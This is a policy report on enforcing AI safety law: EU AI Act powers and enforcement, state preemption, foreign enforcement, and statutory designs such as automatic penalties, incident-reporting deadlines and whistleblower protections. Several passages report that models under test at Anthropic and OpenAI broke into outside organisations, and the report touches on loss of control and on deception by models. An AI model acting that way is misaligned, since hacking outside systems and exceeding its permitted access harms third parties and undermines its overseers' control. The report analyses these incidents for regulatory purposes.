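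If a bar on state law has an expiry date, Congress must vote again to extend it. A three-year bar that began in early 2027 would cover the rest of Trump's term and end in early 2030, a year into the next presidency. Temporary bars can also become permanent. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access, then renewed it repeatedly and removed the end date in 2016.

Letting states enforce the federal standard is the most direct protection against a passive agency, and it keeps one rule for the whole country. Congress can invite state officials to do this but cannot compel them. They would need the incident reports and audit results, since the New York lending case shows that a right to sue is of little use without access to records. The main duties should also be in the statute, where an agency head cannot weaken them by rewriting a rule.

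Congress could also make preemption depend on federal performance. State laws would stay in force until the federal rules took effect, and would return if CAISI had not licensed any auditors or reviewed any developers by a fixed date. The test would have to use facts that a court can check. If the commerce secretary could certify that the system was working, a secretary who had abandoned it could still block state laws.

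## Foreign and international enforcement

Congress could disable every state AI enforcer at once by displacing state laws such as California's, but it cannot displace foreign laws such as Europe's. The president also cannot fire foreign regulators, though he can threaten their governments with tariffs.

### How a foreign law reaches an American company

A government can set conditions on what companies sell in its market, wherever they are based. For example, the law firm Cooley (2026) explains that the European Union (EU) AI Act applies to companies worldwide that place AI on the EU market. The Act also ties its maximum fines to a company's worldwide annual revenue, not just its European sales.

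The company in the deterrence example can save $10 million by leaving out a safeguard. If its worldwide revenue is $20 billion, the maximum fine of 3 percent would be $600 million, and a 1.7 percent chance of that fine would make the safeguard worthwhile. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the fine were a tenth as large, the chance would have to be almost 17 percent.

The company could also stop selling in Europe. Suppose it earns 15 percent of its revenue there and keeps 30 percent of that as profit, or $900 million a year. It will not give that up to save $10 million. But if a market provided only 2 percent of its revenue, the yearly profit would be $120 million, and one maximum fine would equal five years of profit from that market. A small country that copied the EU's fines might therefore drive companies away without changing how they behave.

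European rules protect Americans only if companies also follow them outside Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article. She argued that it requires a large market, officials able to enforce the rules, the political will to make them strict, a target that cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that is costly to make in separate versions. Rules about consumer products often qualify because consumers can't move elsewhere as easily as investors can move their money.

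Whether a company applies a foreign rule worldwide depends heavily on the cost of making separate versions, as Apple's products show. After the EU required a common charging port, Apple put it on new iPhones everywhere. When another EU law made Apple allow rival app stores, it at first allowed them only in the EU.

Whether a European AI rule benefits users elsewhere depends on how easily developers can limit compliance to Europe. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release should benefit users elsewhere too, because training a separate frontier model for Europe would be very expensive. But a developer can cheaply detect where a user is and add a label, filter or age check only for users in Europe.

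A regulator cannot use market access as leverage over a company that does not want to do business in its market. Data protection regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI more than €90 million in total over its database of faces. Clearview said it had no offices or customers in the EU and has largely ignored the fines. A private lawsuit in Illinois did more than the fines to change what the company sells.

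### What the AI Act requires of model developers

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control. They must report serious incidents too. The Act presumes that these extra duties apply if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order.

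Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it but Meta did not, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, but Meta must still meet its legal duties, so it has to prove its compliance in another way and can expect more questions from regulators.

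The Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to failing to supply requested information, according to *Article 101*, the European Commission's summary of the penalty rules.

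The Commission's procedural rules, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), give it stronger tools than the FTC has. Evaluators can ask for source code, model weights and any access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what they are testing. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Once it has opened proceedings, it needs a formal decision to close them, so it cannot let a case lapse, though it can still choose not to open one.

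The Commission has five years after a violation to impose a fine, which is longer than a presidential term. A developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Those courts do overturn large fines, but slowly. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and Intel's final victory came in 2024.

Amendments to the EU AI Act, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They postponed parts of the Act but not enforcement of its rules on general-purpose models.

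| Rules | Date | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Enforceable from August 2026 | No delay |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Older systems have until December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material | December 2026 | New rule |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | December 2027 | Postponed from August 2026 |
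| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028 | Postponed from August 2027 |

### Requests but no fines

On its website, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as a "first tool of choice" for the AI Office, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, had found the office's earlier approach very cooperative. The Commission's public tone hardened in September. Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* quotes a spokesman who said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models.

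By then, Anthropic had disclosed that a model it was testing had broken into three outside organisations. An OpenAI model had also broken into Hugging Face. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On October 9 the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission. The Commission later asked for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

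Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of December 6, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any fine would probably take much longer. In December 2023 the Commission opened its first case against Musk's social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It fined X €120 million two years later. At that speed, an AI case opened in January 2027 would end in January 2029, when Trump's term ends.

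The EU has few staff to enforce its AI Act. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

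These first four months are a poor test of whether Europe can replace American enforcement, because the FTC and state attorneys general were active too.

### Models that stay inside the lab

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans disagree, because the companies may have failed to assess risks properly during internal research. That argument would be stronger if a developer had been testing a version of a model it already sold in Europe.

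California's incident-reporting rule also excludes this kind of test. Two enforcers on different continents, with no political ties, could therefore both fail to act on the same incident because their legislatures excluded the same activity.

A developer could also keep a powerful model inside its American offices and use it only to speed up its own research. The Act's preamble excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service, as long as they do not affect people's rights in the EU. A model like that could still attack a European company.

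The EU may not hear of such an attack until the developer announces it. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned about the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check these declarations, for example by measuring how much computing power a developer used.

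### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration treats European action against American technology companies as a trade dispute. In February 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose fines or digital taxes he considered unfair. After the European Commission fined X that December, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States.

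The threats worked on Canada, which dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. They were less effective against the EU. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under its Digital Markets Act, far below the legal maximum of 10 percent of worldwide turnover. That September it fined Google €2.95 billion over online advertising, after the EU's trade commissioner reportedly delayed the decision.

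Enforcement continued in 2026. The Commission opened an investigation into X in January over sexual images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) mentions billions of euros in fines on large technology companies in late July. American pressure may have delayed or reduced some penalties, but the Commission still imposed them.

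Washington's influence on the AI Omnibus is harder to judge. American officials had criticised the AI Act, but so had large European companies, and the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. The Omnibus did not postpone the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most to American frontier developers. Washington would probably have targeted those rules first if it had dictated the amendments.

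The AI Office is still poorly protected from this pressure. It is part of the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade deals, so the commissioners who decide whether to fine OpenAI have to think about tariffs on European cars. An independent AI regulator would not have that conflict.

### When Washington paused bribery enforcement

Foreign bribery is a better test of whether other countries can fill in when American enforcement recedes. When Trump paused enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in February 2025, other countries already had laws against the same conduct. Britain's Bribery Act can apply to any company that does business in Britain, even for a bribe in a third country. On March 20, prosecutors from Britain, France and Switzerland formed a task force to share methods and cooperate on cases.

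American enforcement did not stop completely. In June 2025 the Justice Department issued guidelines that favoured cases involving drug cartels or harm to American competitors. It took $4.7 million from the insurer Liberty Mutual in August without prosecuting it, charged the voting technology company Smartmatic in October, and reached a $118 million settlement with a Guatemalan telecoms company in November. But in 2024, American settlements with just three companies, SAP, Gunvor and Trafigura, totalled about $1 billion.

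The European results that followed in 2025 were modest by comparison. In April, Britain's Serious Fraud Office charged United Insurance Brokers with failing to prevent bribery in Ecuador between 2013 and 2016. In July, French prosecutors settled with Exclusive Networks, a French cybersecurity distributor, for about €16 million over bribery in Asia. Switzerland's conviction of Trafigura over bribes in Angola came in January, before the American pause. None of these cases continued an investigation that the Justice Department had dropped.

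Bribery investigations often take years, so foreign authorities may have opened some in response to the pause that are still secret. But there is some reason to doubt that foreign cases will replace the missing American ones. Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, found that a country was about twenty times more likely to enforce its own foreign bribery law after American authorities had applied American bribery law there. If American cases encourage foreign ones, a long decline in American enforcement could reduce foreign enforcement too.

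Foreign enforcement can also depend on joint work with American investigators. Airbus paid €3.6 billion in 2020 to settle bribery investigations by France, Britain and the United States, and most of the money went to France and Britain. Those two countries were clearly capable of leading a large case, but they worked alongside American investigators. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand evidence directly from a developer, which makes it less dependent on American help.

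### Institutes, networks and a treaty

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has more technical expertise than most regulators but no power to compel developers, so it tests models by agreement. Companies have some reason to cooperate, since the institute can find problems they missed. In 2025, OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. But a developer that expects an embarrassing result can refuse access or delay it until after release.

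Britain can compel companies under other laws. Its communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine online services up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue for failing to protect users from illegal content. It opened its own investigation into X over Grok's images in January 2026. Ofcom's power covers harm on a platform, so it would not apply to an unsafe test inside a laboratory.

The institutes also work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Christoph lists the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea among its members and says they are developing shared approaches to evaluating models. The network has no power over developers or its own members, but it could help enforcers by giving them a common test, so that a company could not dismiss a bad result as the product of one country's peculiar method.

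The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It would bind the countries that ratify it, not companies, and each country can choose how to address risks from private developers. The treaty has no court or fines of its own, and it exempts national security activities. The Biden administration signed it, but the United States has not ratified it, so nobody can use it to restrain an American company if the US government is unwilling to do so.

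Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after Trump's party lost control of Congress in November. The open letter supports Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. Any such body would be most needed under a hostile American administration, but it would depend on that administration's cooperation to inspect American laboratories.

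### Other voters and withheld products

European enforcement can swing too. The Commission proposed the Omnibus only fifteen months after the AI Act entered into force, and the main rules on high-risk systems were delayed by sixteen months. National governments nominate the commissioners, so elections in Europe can change how strictly the Commission enforces the law. These swings need not coincide with American ones, which makes European enforcement useful as a backstop, but a period of weak enforcement on both sides of the Atlantic is quite possible.

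Americans also can't vote for European officials, whereas a Texan who dislikes California's AI law can at least ask Congress to override it. European enforcement is easy to defend when a model threatens people in Europe, as one that hacks outside companies might, but harder to defend when it determines which features Americans can use at home.

American companies may also suspect protectionism, especially since the open letter calling for full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market, argues that this would benefit European companies. The Commission could address this suspicion by publishing its reasons and applying the same tests to Mistral, a French developer.

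Strict rules can also keep products out of Europe. Google launched its Bard chatbot there almost four months later than in the United States, and in 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models, citing unpredictable regulation. A delay may be worthwhile if it gives a developer time to fix a dangerous model. But a developer that withholds a model altogether also avoids European supervision of it, even while Americans use it.

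The US government could also cut off European regulators' access to American models. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models applied to all foreign nationals, so as written they would have covered the AI Office's evaluators. An administration that wanted to protect a favoured developer from European testing could try similar controls.

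## Statutes that leave less to the enforcer's choice

State attorneys general, private plaintiffs and European regulators can all act when a federal agency stops enforcing a law, but any of them can lose interest too. A legislature can reduce this risk by writing the law so that less depends on whether an official wants to act.

### What happens when officials do nothing

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so if the FDA stops working, new drugs stay off the market. A company can sell a chatbot without prior approval, and although the FTC may sue it later, the chatbot stays on sale if the FTC stops working.

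Drug law once worked more like consumer protection. Under a 1938 statute, an application to sell a drug took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The application was still pending when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, so keeping a drug off the market no longer depended on a reviewer's persistence.

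Prior approval also delays patients' access to useful drugs. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. Reviews became much faster, but the FDA came to depend on the industry for a large part of its budget.

| Legal default | If officials are idle | If officials are hostile to the industry | If one company has captured them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Nothing new goes on sale | They can block a product by not reading the file | They can approve its products and stall its rivals' |
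| Punishment afterwards | Everything goes on sale | They must build a case and win it | They can ignore its violations |
| Notice and a waiting period | Products go on sale after the wait | They must object by a deadline | They can let its products through and object to its rivals' |

Companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and usually wait 30 days. They can then go ahead unless the government asks for more information or a judge stops them. A similar AI law could require a developer to file its safety test results 30 days before releasing a model. If the agency did nothing, the developer could still release a dangerous model, but the filing would give a state or a later administration dated evidence of what the developer knew.

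Requiring full prior approval for frontier models would be risky while the president can fire the people who grant it. A commission without enough members to vote could not approve any model, however safe. Approval before release would also have come too late to prevent OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

### Penalties that nobody has to impose

The penalty in the acid rain programme, which Congress created in 1990, is almost automatic. A power plant must hold an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, a plant that emits more than its allowances cover owes $2,000 per excess ton, adjusted for inflation and "due and payable without demand". The EPA (2025) put the charge for 2026 at $5,200 per ton. The plant must also offset the excess, normally in the following year.

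Plants in the acid rain programme measure their emissions continuously. If data are missing and the owner cannot otherwise show what the plant emitted, the EPA must treat the plant as having run without pollution controls for the whole period of missing data. This removes most of the incentive to let a monitor fail. Heitz and colleagues note that in an ordinary air pollution case, the EPA can choose not to collect a penalty even after a court has imposed it. Under the acid rain programme, failing to pay is a separate violation, and the statute preserves citizens' right to sue.

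Every plant in the programme complied in 2021, according to the EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report*, but by then compliance was easy. The plants emitted 935,750 tons of sulphur dioxide, against an annual cap of 8.95 million, and had more than 71 million unused allowances, enough for about 76 years at that rate. Power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions rose by 18 percent in 2025, according to an environmental group's analysis summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Power Plant Pollution Rose Last Year, Green Group Analysis Finds* (2026). The automatic penalty could do little to prevent this, because plants had so many spare allowances that the limit it enforced barely constrained them.

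Congress can also abolish an automatic penalty, as it did in July 2025 when it cut the fuel economy penalty to zero. By 2024, a carmaker owed $17 per vehicle for every tenth of a mile per gallon its fleet fell short of the standard. Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties* calculates that 100,000 vehicles falling one mile per gallon short would have cost $17 million. The first Trump administration had tried to delay and then cancel an earlier increase in the rate, but a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2018 and 2020, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Penalties* (2025).

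Regulators then told carmakers they would owe no penalties for any model year from 2022 on, according to Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025). If the penalties had come due within months, Congress's change would have spared carmakers less.

A penalty is also less automatic if an official must first declare a violation. In areas with the worst smog, the Clean Air Act makes large polluters pay a fee when the area misses its deadline for clean air. The fee applies to each ton above 80 percent of a plant's baseline emissions, according to the EPA's *Guidance on Developing Fee Programs Required by Clean Air Act Section 185*. California's San Joaquin Valley missed its deadline in June 2024. The EPA's *Finding of Failure To Attain the 1997 8-Hour Ozone Standards* (2025), which made the fee programme compulsory there, took effect 16 months later.

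The EPA can also choose to stop a penalty clock that is already running. Sanctions over a missing fee programme in the Sacramento area were due to begin in July 2011. A sanctions table from the EPA (2026) shows that the agency deferred them seven weeks before that, relying on a proposal it published the same day. It may have had good reasons for using its discretion this way.

### Deadlines that a judge can enforce

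The Clean Air Act also lets people sue the EPA when it fails to perform a mandatory duty. In 2025 the agency proposed a settlement that would require it to decide whether two areas had met a smog standard. The deadlines were October 2025 for Mariposa County, California, and February 2026 for the Phoenix area, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Settlement Sets Deadlines for Clean-Air Decisions in Two Areas* (2025).

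Courts will not enforce every duty that a statute states with the word "shall". In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), conservationists argued that the Bureau of Land Management had let off-road vehicles damage land that Congress had told it to keep suitable for preservation as wilderness. The justices unanimously ruled against them, holding that a judge can compel an agency to act only if it has failed to take a "discrete" action that the law requires. Congress had required the bureau to meet a goal but let it choose how. The ruling also bars a "broad programmatic attack" on how an agency does its job.

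A duty to "ensure that frontier models are safe" would probably fail this test, while a duty to publish a decision within 60 days of receiving an incident report would probably pass. Even then, a judge could usually order the agency only to decide, not to reach a particular decision, so a neglectful agency could meet every deadline by deciding to do nothing.

An agency can also reinterpret its duties. In June 2026 the EPA (2026) proposed that when an area moves into a more serious smog category, only the new category's requirements should apply. The area would then no longer have to meet some of the requirements it had not yet met under its old category. Precise wording in the statute makes such reinterpretations harder to defend in court.

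### Who receives the reports

Public reports let outsiders enforce a law, as environmental groups did with factories' discharge records in the 1980s. But an agency that sets the reporting dates can postpone them. The EPA moved one year's deadline for greenhouse gas reports from March to October (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026).

California and New York set the deadlines for reporting AI incidents in statute, so officials cannot change them, but both states keep the reports confidential. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports from developers but lets it ignore those from the public. The office does not have to forward any report to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for a penalty. In New York, the final RAISE Act (New York State Senate,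 *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) sends reports to an office within the state's financial regulator, which only has to consider forwarding them to the attorney general. The public will get annual summaries without company names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

Both states can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's own. New York requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report, but California does not. If the federal government adopted such a rule and federal officials then lost interest in enforcing it, those officials could hold the only copy of a report about a California company. California could fix this by requiring developers to send every report to its attorney general at the same time.

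### Employees who know first

Deadlines are little use if a developer hides an incident, so SB 53 protects employees who manage the most serious risks. They can report a danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what the developer has done in response.

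According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments removed contractors from SB 53's new whistleblower protections. Those protections also do not cover going to the press, though that may be an employee's best option when officials are not interested. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final law has no whistleblower protections.

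Paying whistleblowers can encourage reports but does not make officials act on them. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases and has paid out more than $2 billion. If the agency doesn't bring a successful case, the whistleblower normally gets nothing.

### Reasons, records and time limits

A law can also make officials explain why they closed a case. One example is the labour law that *Heckler* contrasted with the drug statute. In *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the Secretary of Labor must give a union member written reasons for refusing to sue over a disputed election. A judge can check whether those reasons are rational, but normally not whether they are true. This protection can become very weak, as with the Federal Election Commission's deadlocks, which courts cannot review.

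An AI statute could therefore require the agency to answer specific questions, such as whether staff found a violation and whether they recommended bringing a case. Steel also proposed stronger disclosure of lobbying over enforcement, and an agency could publish those disclosures alongside its reasons. Publication can harm a company that did nothing wrong, so the agency could withhold the company's name when the evidence shows no violation.

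Later officials can reopen a neglected case only if the evidence and the legal claim survive. The limitation period for most federal civil penalties is five years. The Supreme Court held in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) that this period starts when a fraud occurs, not when the government discovers it. If a company broke the law on the first day of a lax four-year term, the next administration would have one year to investigate and sue. After two lax terms, the claim would have expired. A ten-year period would still leave the next administration two years.

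SB 53 does not set a limitation period, so California's general rule, which gives the state only one year to sue for a statutory penalty, may apply. The state's unfair competition law allows four years, which gives the attorney general another reason to rely on it. The five-year retention requirements in SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only the information developers redact from published documents, not test logs, which would show what a model did.

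Record-keeping rules need enforcement too, and the SEC's current leaders have disowned many of their predecessors' record-keeping cases. The acid rain programme's treatment of missing data offers a partial solution. If a developer cannot produce the logs of a test, the law could presume that any incident during that test was serious enough to report.

### What a clerk could check

A clerk with a calendar and a web browser could check whether companies comply with several duties in the California and New York laws, but checking others requires access to the company or expert judgement.

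| Duty of a large developer | SB 53 | RAISE Act | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | The developer's website |
| Publish major changes with a justification | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Dated copies of the framework |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Internal records of when the developer found out |
| File ownership and contact details | No | At least every two years | The state's published list |
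| Follow its own framework | Yes | Yes | Internal access and some judgement |
| Release only acceptably safe models | No | No | Expert judgement |

New York considered a duty of the last kind. The version its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Without that duty, officials have less room for favouritism or overreach, but less power to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model if its paperwork is thorough.

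Even the incident deadline involves some judgement. It applies only if the event counts as a critical safety incident, and some kinds of deception by a model count only if they show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Neither state makes its penalties automatic, even for duties that are easy to check. The attorney general must sue, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. New York comes closest with its filing rule, which bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current filing. But officials "may" charge a late filer $1,000 a day after a hearing, so they can also choose not to. Even if they did, a full year's delay would cost only $365,000. A legislature could instead make a fixed sum due for each day that a framework is missing from a developer's website. At $100,000 a day, the total would reach $10 million after 100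 days, matching the cost of the safeguard in the deterrence example.

An automatic charge could not ensure that a framework is strong. Developers write their own frameworks and can weaken them later, as long as they publish the change and a justification. A weak framework, like the acid rain programme's loose cap, is easy to comply with. Independent audits could expose weak frameworks, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits every year from 2030, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law dropped that requirement and instead has developers describe how they use outside assessors.

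### Rules that go out of date

The main objection to detailed statutes is that AI changes faster than legislatures do. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The laws will not cover equally dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less computing power, and they will cover models that nobody worries about if training at that scale becomes routine. The acid rain programme had this problem too. Congress adjusted the penalty for inflation but did not adjust the cap for cleaner technology, so the cap became almost irrelevant.

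SB 53 tries to limit the problem by mainly requiring disclosure rather than specific safety measures. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as a way to gather evidence for later rules without freezing the technology. The law also requires California's technology department to recommend updates to its main definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature can ignore the recommendations. New York's office will also recommend changes, and it can add some reporting requirements itself. That power makes New York's law more adaptable but returns some discretion to officials.

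An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a law, but it also lets opponents end the law by blocking its renewal. Congress used a better default for closing military bases. An independent commission drew up a list, and once the president approved it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list. An AI law could treat a new computing threshold the same way, so that if legislators did nothing, the law would be updated rather than expire.

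Legislators can also refer to technical standards that outside bodies keep up to date. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards, though not to adopt any particular one. But AI companies employ many of the experts who write such standards and may push for lenient ones. Standards can also arrive late, as they did for the EU's rules on high-risk AI.

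Automatic rules will stay useful longer if they depend on simple facts. Even when 10²⁶ operations is an ordinary amount of training, it will still be clear whether a model broke into an outside computer without permission. A law could require developers to report any such break-in within 72 hours of discovering it, whether or not anyone was hurt, and charge them for each day the report is late. The charge should apply only to the delay, because charging for the break-in itself would give developers a reason to hide it.
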